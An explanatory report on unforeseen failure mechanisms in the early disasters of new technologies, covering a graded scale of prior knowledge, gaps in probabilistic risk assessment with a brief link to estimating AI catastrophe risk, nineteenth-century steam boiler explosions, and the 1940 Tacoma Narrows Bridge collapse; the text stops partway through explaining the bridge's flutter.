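# Unforeseen failure mechanisms in the early disasters of new technologies

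## What it means for a failure mechanism to be unforeseen

An unforeseen failure mechanism is a process that wrecks a machine or structure and that its designers had not recognised as a threat. Engineers have encountered such mechanisms in the early years of several technologies, including steam boilers, long suspension bridges, welded ships, jet airliners and nuclear reactors. The mechanisms look obvious in textbooks now, but it is harder to say how obvious they were beforehand, and to whom.

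Any estimate of how often disasters with new technologies have unforeseen causes depends heavily on what "unforeseen" means. People use the word for a mechanism that no scientist knew about, for one described in published work that the design team had not read, and for a danger that everyone knew about but underestimated.

### Mechanisms, causes and first designs

A failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or computational process by which a system fails. A fatigue crack that grows a little with every load until the metal parts is one; a program that counts past the largest number it can store is another. Electropedia's *failure mechanism* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has nearly the same meaning: a process that leads to failure, whether physical, chemical, logical or a mixture. (The commission has since marked the entry obsolete,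 but the idea is still in daily use.)

A failure mechanism is different from a failure cause, which Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024) defines as the "set of circumstances that leads to failure". Those circumstances can arise at any stage from specification to maintenance. If a mechanic skips an inspection and a crack then grows through a wing spar, the skipped inspection is a cause and the growth of the crack is the mechanism, which everyone involved may have understood well.

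A count of unforeseen failures can be misleading if it confuses mechanisms unknown to the engineer with mechanisms unknown to specialists. In *Analysis of Structural Failures*, Blockley (1977) scored 23 major structural accidents, ranked them by how inevitable they had been, and found that human error of one form or another was the dominant reason for failure. This doesn't quite show that unforeseen mechanisms were unimportant, because an engineer who has never heard of a hazard that specialists have already described has arguably made a human error and has also been surprised by the mechanism.

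"First generation" here means the first designs of a technology in regular use, before service experience has corrected them. This excludes prototypes that fail in testing and later models whose designers have read the accident reports on earlier ones. *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) gives the reason for looking at early designs in particular. Downer, a sociologist, writes about "epistemic accidents", which are caused by a false belief that was well founded by the standards of its time. He argues that once experts have found the false belief, they have no excuse for letting it cause another accident. So if unforeseen mechanisms matter anywhere, they should matter most in the first generation.

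### Five degrees of prior knowledge

Sorting disasters into "foreseen" and "unforeseen" loses most of the useful information, because people often know about a failure mechanism only in part. The scale below, which was devised for this report and is not a standard one, grades each mechanism by what people knew about it during design.

1. **Unknown to science.** In 1600 a family falls ill from clear, sweet-tasting well water, and nobody alive knows that bacteria exist.
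2. **Known to science but not to the designers.** Someone mixes bleach with an acidic toilet cleaner and chlorine gas comes off; any chemist could have warned them.
3. **Known to the designers but judged not to apply.** A driver who knows all about black ice keeps up speed because the air is just above freezing, and the bridge deck is colder than the air.
4. **Known but underestimated in size.** A household puts its boxes on a low shelf in the cellar, ready for ankle-deep water, and the flood comes up to the waist.
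5. **Known and not acted on.** A tenant knows that the battery in the smoke alarm is dead and leaves it there.

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Aven (2015) distinguishes three types of extreme surprise: events unknown to everybody, events that others know about but we do not, and events we have thought of but judged too improbable to believe in. These types correspond fairly well to degrees 1 to 3, at the top of the scale, though an event wrongly judged to have a negligible probability could also belong at degree 4.

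The scale gives two senses of "unforeseen". In the strict sense, a mechanism is unforeseen if it was unknown to science when the designers did their work, which covers only degree 1. In the broad sense, it is unforeseen if the designers had not recognised it as a threat to their design, which covers degrees 1 to 3. The driver on the bridge is an example of the broad sense, because the driver knew what ice is but did not think it was a danger on that road that day.

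*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, written for NASA by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, uses a third, wider category that includes both the risks missing from an assessment and the risks that the assessors rated too low. This category covers degrees 1 to 4, so figures for "unknown or underappreciated" risk will be higher than figures for unforeseen mechanisms in either of the narrower senses.

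The share of disasters with unforeseen causes can vary widely with the definition. Suppose there are ten disasters, with one at degree 1, two each at degrees 2, 3 and 4, and three at degree 5. The share is 10% in the strict sense and 50% in the broad one, while the NASA category covers 70%. A writer can therefore choose the figure that best supports their argument.

### How one accident gets several labels

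Even when the senses of "unforeseen" are fixed, two careful people can classify the same accident differently, partly because one person may foresee what another does not. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) describe a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. He would have said that reaching inside was not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have answered very differently. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and the same is true of surprise. A research brief from ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, notes that the essayist Nassim Taleb portrays the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a "black swan", his term for an extreme event that nobody expected, while other writers call them a predictable surprise.

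Writers classify the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami overwhelmed the flood defences, in different ways. Downer thinks one could call it an epistemic accident "at least in part", because the defences rested on a belief about the largest possible earthquake that matched the best seismology at the time of design. He adds in a footnote that seismology later moved on and the plant arguably did not keep up, which weakens the excuse to the extent that one expects operators to rebuild when the science changes. Benjamin and his co-authors attribute the accident to a known risk. They note, also in a footnote, that some would call the risk underappreciated, and that one cannot tell from a single accident whether the estimate was wrong or the plant was unlucky.

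All of these people report the facts accurately, but they disagree partly about which date to use. A mechanism can be at degree 1 during design and at degree 5 twenty years later, after journals have described it and the owner has done nothing. The resulting accident counts as an honest surprise if it is classified by the date of design, but as negligence if it is classified by the date of the accident. The scale here uses the date of design and treats ignoring what was learned afterwards as a separate fault.

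The rest of the disagreement is about how finely to describe the mechanism. Before Fukushima, everyone knew that a tsunami could flood a coastal plant, but they may well not have known that an earthquake of that size, off that coast, could send a wave of that height. A detailed enough description makes any accident unprecedented, while one as loose as "the metal broke" makes every failure foreseen. The sensible level of detail is the one at which the knowledge would have changed the design. That puts the Fukushima tsunami at degree 4, since the designers built flood defences but made them too low, though a reasonable person could choose a different degree.

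### What a probabilistic risk assessment adds up

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries have a formal way of writing down what they foresee. A probabilistic risk assessment is an estimate of accident probability that analysts make by listing failure scenarios and adding up their probabilities. NRC's *Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA)*, a glossary entry of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The questions go back to Kaplan and Garrick, who wrote a risk as a set of triplets,

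R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. Paté-Cornell (2025) still describes quantitative risk analysis in these terms, as a computation of the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

The analysts start from events that could set off an accident, such as a broken pipe, and trace how the safety systems might respond or fail to respond to each one. They break every failure down into smaller ones until they reach parts with failure data, such as a valve that sticks once in so many thousand operations. They use these data to calculate a probability for each scenario, then combine the scenarios into a total.

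A household could estimate the risk of a flooded cellar in the same way. Suppose that in any one year there is a 2% chance that the river comes over its bank, a 1% chance that a pipe bursts and a 1% chance that the drain blocks. The household would put the chance of a flood at about 4%. If groundwater can also rise through the floor but nobody in the house has thought of it, the estimate leaves it out. The household has then unintentionally given groundwater a probability of zero rather than a low one.

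Everett and Dezfuli (2018) try to correct this weakness in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. They point out that adding up the listed events and treating the total as the system's risk assumes that the list is complete. The usual error bars don't solve this problem, because they reflect only uncertainty about the probabilities of the listed events. The gaps are also not random. Benjamin and colleagues note that the method is good at finding failures that spread along the connections engineers built on purpose, but generally poor at finding those in which one part affects another in a way that has little to do with its intended function.

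The NRC's 2017 guidance separates omissions that analysts know about from those they do not. For a known omission, such as earthquakes left out for lack of time, analysts can work out a worst case and show that it would not matter much. They cannot do this for a failure mechanism nobody has recognised, so the NRC relies on safety margins, meaning extra strength and capacity beyond what the analysis calls for. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) calls incompleteness the most prominent criticism of risk analysis, but he attributes much of it to choice, because analysts know how to do fuller assessments and regulations do not require them. He is probably right about known omissions, but his complaint doesn't apply to those at degree 1.

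In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick considered the objection of a critic who worries only about the scenarios nobody has thought of, and so will never trust any analysis. They agreed that an analysis can miss such scenarios but rejected the critic's conclusion. The alternatives to building a reactor also have unlisted risks, so missing scenarios alone are not a reason to reject the reactor. This reply is weaker when one option is new and the other is old, because decades of service will have revealed more of the old one's surprises.

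Their practical suggestion, which holds up better, is to add "other" to the list and estimate its probability. The estimate can always draw on the fact that nothing under "other" has happened yet, but this is weak evidence for a first-generation technology. For example, a rocket with a 1-in-20 chance of being lost on each flight has about a 60% chance of surviving its first ten flights.

### A share of causes and a probability of disaster

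Even if most early disasters had unforeseen causes, that does not mean an unforeseen disaster is likely. The share of disasters with unforeseen causes is calculated only from disasters that happened. Estimating the probability of a disaster also requires counting the many occasions on which one could have happened but did not.

Two hypothetical technologies each have a thousand machines in service. The first has two disasters, both from mechanisms that nobody had recognised. The second has two hundred, twenty of them from such mechanisms. Unforeseen mechanisms caused 100% of the first technology's disasters and 10% of the second's, yet a machine of the second kind is ten times as likely to have a disaster from an unforeseen mechanism and a hundred times as likely to have any disaster.

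Everett and Dezfuli have notation that keeps the two apart. They write P_K for the probability of failure from known causes, P_U for the probability from unknown causes and P_T for the total. On the assumption that known and unknown causes strike independently,

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

In their worked illustration, the analysis finds a 10% chance of failure, while experience with similar systems suggests 30%. The formula gives about 22% for the unknown causes, slightly more than the difference of 20%, because known and unknown causes can both strike the same system. They call the ratio P_K / P_T the completeness of the analysis, and here it is one third. It would also be one third if the two figures were 0.1% and 0.3%. Like a share, completeness can be used to scale up an estimate, but it doesn't show whether that estimate was large or small. Benjamin and colleagues use the inverse,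 a risk ratio K, which is the total risk at first use divided by the risk from causes known and correctly rated at the time.

Everett and Dezfuli take the total that the method requires from the record of similar systems. Rockets have such a record, in which the failure rate has stopped falling at around one in 200 launches, so few people would believe a claim that a new design would do much better than one in 500.

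People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI systems on the scale of whole societies or the species, have no such record, because there are no earlier superintelligent machines from which to calculate a failure rate. Garrick included "machine super intelligence" among the hazards that his profession ought to quantify. Anyone who tries will begin as he would, with a list of scenarios and a probability for each, and will then need a probability for "other", the scenarios missing from the list. The early history of other technologies is one of the few places to look for that number.

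The share of past disasters that had unforeseen mechanisms can serve as a rough estimate of how much of the risk in new technologies comes from mechanisms on nobody's list. Someone whose listed scenarios add up to 2% should raise the total to about 4% if half of the risk comes from unlisted mechanisms, and to about 20% if nine tenths does. Someone who starts from 0.01% should raise it to 0.1% if nine tenths does. The share cannot settle the disagreement between these two people, since it multiplies both of their figures by the same factor. It is relevant when a sceptic argues that things won't go wrong because nobody has described a convincing way they could. The strength of that argument depends on how often someone could have described the mechanisms of earlier disasters in advance.

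The strict and broad senses also differ in whether an outsider could have listed the mechanism. A mechanism at degree 2 is missing from the designers' list but might be on the list of an outsider who reads widely, and an outsider who distrusts the designers' assurances can put a mechanism at degree 3 back on. Only mechanisms at degree 1 could not be on anyone's list. An AI company that draws up its own list of dangers should therefore care about the broad share, while an analyst who has collected everyone's lists can use a figure closer to the strict share.

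## Steam boiler explosions in the nineteenth century

Steam boiler explosions killed people throughout the nineteenth century, while engineers argued about the causes. Some believed that the worst explosions had a cause unknown to science. Other engineers' records and experiments show that this was wrong for the great majority of explosions, though a few mechanisms went unrecognised until much later.

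### Why high-pressure boilers were so destructive

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Water boils at a higher temperature under pressure than in the open air, so a large working boiler holds tons of water that is too hot to stay liquid at atmospheric pressure. If the shell splits, the pressure drops and some of this water turns to steam at once. As this steam escapes, the pressure drops further and more water boils, until the remaining water has cooled to its ordinary boiling point.

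In 1863, the astronomer George Airy and the engineer William Rankine both published calculations of the energy involved in a boiler explosion. Airy calculated that a cubic foot of water at 60 pounds per square inch has the destructive energy of a pound of gunpowder, a result that Thurston (1892), an American professor of engineering, repeats in *A Manual of Steam-Boilers*. Very little of the energy comes from steam already in the boiler. Thurston describes a type of boiler, then still in use on Hudson River steamboats, that held nearly 20 tons of water and 70 pounds of steam. Only 2% of the available energy was in the steam, and the total was enough to throw the boiler a third of a mile into the air.

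Early steam engines posed little danger of explosion. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) describes boilers that worked at or below atmospheric pressure, many of which were crushed by the outside air. Pressure mattered so little that makers proposed wooden shells hooped like barrels. James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England designed high-pressure engines. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson recounts the move from Watt's engines to high-pressure ones in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a paper from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

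Higher pressure also puts more strain on the shell. In a cylindrical boiler the stress that pulls the plates apart along the length of the shell is

σ = pr / t,

where p is the pressure, r the radius of the shell and t the thickness of the plate. Doubling the pressure doubles the stress, and so does losing half the thickness to rust. An old boiler can therefore burst at a pressure it has carried safely for years.

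The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat killed several of the crew of the *Washington* in June 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Leveson quotes an estimate by the US Commissioner of Patents that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. In one of the worst, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati on 25 April 1838 with more than 300 passengers aboard, of whom 117 survived.

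*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study of explosions, deaths and steamboat traffic, found that steamboat safety per person-mile had improved steadily from the beginning, despite these totals. The number of deaths could still rise because many more people were travelling by steamboat.

### Theories of a mysterious cause

Marten, the chief engineer of an English boiler insurance company, told his fellow engineers in 1866 that the earliest boilers were so badly made that everyone blamed their weakness for the explosions. Exotic theories came later, when makers had built stronger boilers for high-pressure steam and the explosions were far more violent. Many people could not believe that the expansion of steam alone did so much damage, and their doubt was fairly reasonable until Airy and Rankine worked out how much energy the hot water held.

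One popular theory was that the steam broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded inside the boiler. Red-hot iron can strip the oxygen from steam and leave hydrogen, but the hydrogen can't explode without oxygen, which the iron has already taken up. Michael Faraday told the British Board of Trade in 1859 that the amount of hydrogen would be very small and would exert no more force than the steam. A jury in Leicester still accepted the theory in 1866, when it considered a boiler that Marten thought had failed because its manhole weakened the shell.

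A second theory was that low water caused explosions. If the water level falls, the fire heats bare metal until it glows, and fresh water thrown onto the metal might turn to steam faster than any safety valve could release it. A related idea was that still water could be heated well above its boiling point without boiling, then boil all at once when disturbed. This happens in laboratories, where one experimenter heated tiny globules of pure water to 175°C without boiling them. Thurston thought it very unlikely in a boiler, which holds a huge mass of impure water with air in it.

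The electrical theory, the weakest of the explanations, was that a boiler could build up a charge and discharge it like lightning. Thurston called this absurd, because an iron vessel full of water conducts electricity too well to store it. *Boiler Explosions*, an online archive of heating history, records that the trade magazine *The Manufacturer and Builder* was still rebutting the idea in March 1872.

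### What the Franklin Institute tested

The Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia for promoting the mechanical arts, set up a committee on boiler explosions in 1830. The committee had no money for experiments, so it planned to send out questionnaires. The Secretary of the Treasury then read about the committee in a newspaper and offered to fund the work. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and the federal government funded private research for the first time.

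The experimenters built two small boilers, a glass cylinder 14 inches long with brass ends and an iron cylinder three feet long inside a brick furnace. Each had thermometers and a water-level gauge. Invention & Technology describes the tests that followed.

- **Adding water to an overheated boiler.** A respected steam engineer had claimed that the added water would turn instantly into explosive steam. The pressure fell instead, and the more water the experimenters added, the further it fell.
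- **Overheating the metal.** Copper and iron that had no water against them grew weaker with repeated heating and cooling.
- **Fusible alloys.** French law required steamboat boilers to carry a plug of alloy that would melt at a set temperature and give warning. The experimenters found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy, which made the plug less effective. Bache's remedy was to enclose the alloy in a metal tube, where the heat could reach it but the pressure could not.
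- **Bursting boilers on purpose.** Western steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure caused explosions. The experimenters raised the pressure slowly in a boiler in an abandoned quarry, and it exploded just as dangerously.

They also checked the gauge cocks, taps at different heights that an attendant opened to find the water level. The historian J. G. Burke reports that the cocks did not show the true level and that a clean glass tube was much more reliable. A sailor discussing this passage in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a gCaptain forum thread named after Leveson's paper, gives the plausible explanation that water at high pressure flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, and only an experienced operator can tell it from steam that was already in the boiler. A careful attendant could therefore have let the water run low without knowing it.

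A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure the strength of iron, steel and copper at high temperatures. The Franklin Institute published its first report of experiments in 1836 and its report on materials in 1837.

The results for low water were less clear than the first test suggests. Thurston cites another experiment by the committee, in which pumping water into a red-hot boiler raised the pressure from one atmosphere to twelve within two minutes. The two results are compatible if the first test mainly involved overheated steam, which added water cools, and the second overheated metal, which can boil a lot of water quickly. Thurston tried the experiment himself three times and got a vacuum once, a rise in pressure that the safety valve relieved once, and a violent explosion that wrecked the brickwork once. An engineer in Manchester repeatedly injected water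 into overheated boilers in the 1860s and never produced an explosion.

Water did flash to steam on hot plates, but this did not reliably destroy a boiler. Low water could cause failure more simply, by letting the plates overheat. Iron at a bright red heat has less than a quarter of its normal strength and can give way at ordinary pressure.

In 1830, before the experiments, the committee already attributed most explosions to defective machinery, badly arranged parts or careless management. The experiments ruled out several false explanations and gave engineers measurements for the rest, but they revealed no new mechanism behind the disasters.

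### Counting the causes

For his 1866 paper, Marten collected every record he could find of boiler explosions since 1800. He counted 1,046 explosions and 4,076 deaths. He could not determine the cause of 397 explosions, and attributed the other 649 to the following causes.

| Cause given by Marten | Explosions | Share of the 649 |
|---|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 | 22% |
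| Excess pressure, often from a wedged or overweighted safety valve | 137 | 21% |
| Faulty construction, missing stays, neglected repairs | 125 | 19% |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 | 18% |
| Overheated plates, from low water, scale or bad setting | 114 | 18% |
| Outside causes, such as lightning or fire | 9 | 1% |

Marten warned that many of these causes were probably wrong, and engineers could not list a mechanism they didn't know about. Still, most of the listed causes were dangers that people already understood. A worker who wedged a safety valve shut knew what the valve was for, so that cause is degree 5 on the scale. Corrosion is more often degree 4. Two boilers exploded together at Aberaman in Wales in 1864, after people had watched the corrosion for years and thought it too slight to be dangerous.

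Some makers probably belong at degree 2. Leveson describes many of the engineers who took up high-pressure steam as untrained and poorly skilled, so they may not have known what better engineers could have told them. But Watt had predicted the explosions before the first high-pressure engines went on sale.

Tube collapse is the best candidate for an unforeseen mechanism. To save fuel, makers put the fire in a wide tube that ran through the middle of the boiler, where the steam pressed on it from outside. A long tube can buckle under an outside pressure much lower than the inside pressure needed to burst it. Marten writes that engineers took a considerable time to accept this, and that repeated failures and careful experiments led to the remedy of fitting strengthening rings around the tube. The early collapses were therefore surprises in the broad sense, and some perhaps in the strict sense.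 The later ones were not, because the owners of some works still considered the rings unnecessary after repeated collapses in their own boilers.

If all of these collapses were unforeseen, unforeseen mechanisms, broadly defined, account for 18% of the explosions with a known cause. If only the early collapses were unforeseen, the share is lower, though counting later ones that untrained makers did not foresee would raise it. The 397 unexplained explosions may include more unforeseen failures, but Marten attributed the lack of explanation in many cases to poor records. Newspapers described the damage at length but usually omitted the boiler's construction, size and operating pressure.

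By 1892 Thurston was confident that little remained to be discovered about why boilers exploded. He sorted the proposed causes into known, probable, possible, improbable and absurd, and wondered whether the known causes, such as weak boilers and stuck safety valves, explained every explosion on record. He also thought it entirely feasible to build and run boilers with no danger of explosion.

### Cracks hidden in the seams

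On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a crack in a lap seam, a riveted joint between two overlapping plates.

A boiler shell with a lap seam is slightly out of round because it has a step where the plates overlap. Pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle, which bends the plate slightly at the joint. The plate bends and relaxes each time the boiler heats up and cools down, and after some years a fatigue crack can start along the line of rivets. The crack often begins on a surface that the other plate covers, so an inspector inside the boiler can look directly at the seam and miss it.

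Engineers already knew something about this hidden damage. In 1866 Marten had described "furrowing", in which corrosion cut a narrow groove into the plate along a seam or beside an attachment. He reported the explanation that changes in pressure kept bending the plate there, as a person breaks a piece of iron by bending it back and forth. Engineers had thought locomotive boilers almost completely safe until they found that the barrels were especially prone to furrowing.

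The bending that causes grooves also causes lap-seam cracks, but the cracks form where nobody can see them. A maker who used lap seams after 1866 could have inferred from the visible grooves that such cracks might form. The Brockton boiler is therefore at degree 2 or 3, depending on what its maker had read, so the mechanism was unforeseen in the broad sense but hardly in the strict one.

Caustic embrittlement fits degree 1 better. Some boiler water contains sodium hydroxide (caustic soda), either naturally or because the owner has treated the water to prevent scale. When a little of this water seeps into a riveted seam, the steam escapes and the caustic soda left behind becomes more concentrated. It then attacks the boundaries between the crystals in steel that is under tension, so that a tough plate cracks as if it were brittle. Engineers identified this as a cause of boiler failures only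 in the early twentieth century, so a Victorian boiler maker could hardly have known about it.

Nobody can say how many nineteenth-century explosions these two mechanisms caused. An investigator who found a cracked seam in 1860 would most likely have blamed bad iron or old age, and Marten would have counted the explosion under faulty construction or wear. His figures therefore undercount unforeseen mechanisms. The error is probably too small to change the overall picture, since overpressure, thinned plates and overheated metal left plenty of evidence of their own.

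The Brockton explosion came about a century after the first high-pressure engines, although unforeseen failures ought to be most common in the first generation of a technology. A slow mechanism such as fatigue or chemical attack can take years to cause a failure, and until then the service record looks good. Engineers had also adopted new boiler shapes and higher pressures in the meantime, so their long experience was partly with different machines.

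### Laws, insurers and a code

Governments had advice on preventing boiler explosions well before they acted on it. In 1817, after a cast-iron boiler in London exploded because one side was too thin, a committee of the British Parliament recommended wrought iron, inspection and two safety valves on every boiler. Parliament did not act on the advice. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties, but *Invention & Technology* reports that Congress wasn't interested until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded. The act of 1838 required inspections but gave inspectors almost no power to stop a boat that failed one, and dozens more vessels exploded.

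The act of 1852 created a proper inspection service. Inspectors had to examine every passenger steamer at least once a year and test its boilers with water under pressure, which reveals a weak shell without risking a steam explosion. A correspondent of Scientific American recalled three explosions in a single week before the act, with more than 200 deaths, and comparatively few after it. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* supports him in part, finding that the 1852 law cut explosions dramatically at first, while the 1838 law did not. The study also suggests that federally funded research, and the spread of its results, may have improved safety more than regulation did.

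The act covered only steamboats. Factory and locomotive boilers kept exploding, and Thurston lists 155 explosions in the United States in 1885, with 220 deaths. Private inspectors took on part of the work. In Britain, according to Electric Scotland, the engine maker William Fairbairn founded a public association to deal with explosions, and Marten's employer inspected the boilers it insured. By the start of 1888, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut had inspected 799,582 boilers and found 522,873 defects, according to *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook. Its inspectors were looking for ordinary faults and found roughly two defects for every three inspections.

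Stricter standards seem to have made a large difference. British authorities had enforced high standards since the late nineteenth century, and Leveson reports 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain by 1905, compared with 383 in the United States. The American figure includes 58 deaths at Brockton, but excluding them still leaves 325. Most of the gap must have come from failures that the British already knew how to prevent. Massachusetts wrote its own boiler rules after Brockton, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published a uniform code in 1915.

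### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson studied the steam engine because she thought software engineers were repeating its history. Boiler design had lagged behind engine design, and in her view methods for writing software had similarly fallen behind computer hardware. Engineers in both fields invented things faster than they tested them, and people blamed operators for accidents that designers had made likely.

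Leveson's best parallel between boilers and software concerns safety devices. Engineers fitted boilers with safety valves and fusible plugs, but explosions kept increasing, partly because the engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler and partly because operators had good economic reasons to override the devices. Her software example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where backup parts guard against random breakdowns. It gives much less protection if the teams make the same mistakes, and Leveson cites several experiments that cast doubt on the assumption that their mistakes will differ.

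Nancy Leveson preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, who thought high-voltage electricity too dangerous but lobbied for safety devices rather than a ban, to that of James Watt, who had tried to hold back high-pressure steam. For software, Thomson's approach meant keeping critical programs simple and keeping independent hardware protection. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed the usual hardware interlocks and relied on software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave patients massive overdoses.

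The comparison is an analogy, and Leveson chose the points where the two histories match. Her statement that there was little scientific understanding of boiler explosions is also only partly true. It holds well for the first decades and for early safety devices, such as the fusible plug that steam pressure spoiled. It holds less well after 1837. The Franklin Institute had published its findings by then, and steamboat passengers in the 1840s were in much more danger from people ignoring what engineers knew than from gaps in that knowledge. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852.

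## The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was designed by one of the most respected bridge engineers in the United States, whereas many of the boilers that exploded came from poorly trained makers. The bridge crossed an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, and when it opened on 1 July 1940 only two suspension bridges in the world had longer spans. On 7 November a wind of about 42 miles per hour twisted the deck until it broke up and fell, but no one died. Most specialists now agree on how a steady wind could keep the deck twisting, but still disagree about what started the twisting.

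### A slender deck and the theory behind it

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables strung between towers. Earlier designers usually ran a deep stiffening truss, an open lattice of steel, along each side of the deck to stop it from bending under traffic. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, designed a bridge of this kind for Tacoma. By most accounts the federal Public Works Administration thought it too expensive, and the state turned to Leon Moisseiff, a New York consultant who had worked on the George Washington and Golden Gate bridges. STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* gives the main figures for both designs.

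| | Eldridge | Moisseiff |
|---|---|---|
| Main span | 2,600 feet | 2,800 feet |
| Sag of the cables | 260 feet | 232 feet |
| Stiffening | trusses 25 feet deep | solid plate girders 8 feet deep |
| Cost | $11 million (estimate) | $6.4 million (after bids) |

Moisseiff set the cables 39 feet apart, which made the main span 72 times as long as the deck was wide. The span was also 350 times as long as the girders were deep. The Golden Gate Bridge had less than half that ratio of span to depth and a centre span about three and a half times as heavy, according to a separate STRUCTURE article on the physics of the collapse.

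Moisseiff justified the design with deflection theory, which the Austrian engineer Josef Melan had developed and Moisseiff had translated into English. Melan's insight was that the deck and the cables resist a load together, because a cable already pulled tight by a heavy deck is hard to pull out of shape. In simplified form, the load per foot needed to bend the deck into waves of height y and length λ is

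p = [EI(2π/λ)⁴ + H(2π/λ)²] y,

where EI is the bending stiffness of the girders and H is the tension in the cables. If the waves are twice as long, the girders contribute a sixteenth as much resistance and the cables a quarter as much. On a long span the cables therefore do most of the work, and a designer who wants to save steel can take it out of the girders.

The tension in turn depends on the weight per foot w, the span L and the sag s:

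H = wL² / 8s.

For the same weight per foot, Moisseiff's longer and flatter cables would carry about 30% more tension than Eldridge's. This argument was sound for steady loads, and Moisseiff treated the wind as one, but it did not cover forces that change as the deck moves. According to the American Physical Society, he and his colleague Frederick Lienhard argued that the wind would push the bridge only sideways, not up and down. They allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour. Steady wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so the wind that destroyed the bridge exerted only about an eighth of the steady force they had allowed for.

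Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and girders, but they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They acknowledged that the ratio of span to width was unprecedented but said it should cause no concern. They defended the shallow girders by pointing to the George Washington Bridge, which had no stiffening truss, although that bridge was extremely heavy. Another reviewer, T. L. Condon, admitted he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge, but he was the only one to recommend widening the Tacoma Narrows design.

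### Four months of vertical motion

The deck began to move in the wind while workmen were still building it. RealClearHistory's *An Engineering 'Fail'* (2016) reports that the engineers had already heard rumours, in the summer of 1939, of small waves on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York, another Moisseiff design. Moisseiff assured the Tacoma contractors that the movement was not a problem. David Glenn, the federal field engineer, refused to approve the finished bridge because of what he called faults in the design, but his superiors overruled him.

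Construction workers had already nicknamed the bridge Galloping Gertie, and once it opened drivers came to enjoy the ride. The motion did not simply grow with the wind. Observers recorded waves of 48 inches in a breeze of 3 to 4 miles per hour, yet on other occasions the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35. The bridge authority tried several remedies:

- Hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers worked less well than similar ones on other bridges.
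- Cables that tied the side spans to concrete blocks on the ground snapped in the first windstorm.
- Diagonal ties between the main cables and the girders at mid-span did not stop the motion.

The authority also hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, who tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. He correctly suspected that the flat sides of the girders were part of the trouble, and he recommended cutting holes in them or covering them with rounded fairings. The authority chose the fairings and ordered the steel in early November.

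Nobody in charge thought that the bridge was in danger. Eldridge, who had objected to Moisseiff's changes, told a newspaper that the bounce had no effect on its strength. He said the deck had to rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so it could easily handle a four-foot bounce. Frank Griggs, an engineer who restores historic bridges, notes in STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* that the bridge bounced visibly for months, unlike the Quebec Bridge, which seemed safe almost until it collapsed in 1907.

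Early on 7 November the deck was rising and falling about 37 times a minute in waves about three feet from crest to trough, while eight or nine points along the span stayed still. At around 10 o'clock the motion abruptly slowed to between 12 and 14 cycles a minute, and the two halves of the span began to twist in opposite directions, until the roadway was tilting 45 degrees to one side and then the other. Farquharson filmed it, and walked out onto the bridge to study the motion and try to rescue a dog from an abandoned car. Soon after 11 the hangers began to break, and most of the main span fell into the water.

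### How a steady wind drives a twisting deck

A steady force can cause vibration even though it has no rhythm. When a violinist draws a bow across a string at an even speed, the string's motion changes the bow's grip in a way that adds energy to the motion. Engineers call the vibration flutter when a steady airflow causes it in a structure in a similar way. In *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, Green and Unruh start from Larsen's model to explain how this could happen at Tacoma. The deck's cross-section was a wide, squat H, with the roadway as the crossbar and a solid girder along each edge.

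1. Suppose that the deck is already twisting slightly, and that the windward edge is moving up through the level position. Air breaks away from the girder at that edge and rolls up into a vortex on top of the deck. Pressure inside the vortex is low, so the deck feels a pull upwards at an edge that is already rising. The air has given the deck some energy.
2. The vortex drifts downwind across the deck at about a quarter of the wind speed. Meanwhile the deck reaches its greatest tilt and swings back, so the windward edge falls and the leeward edge rises.
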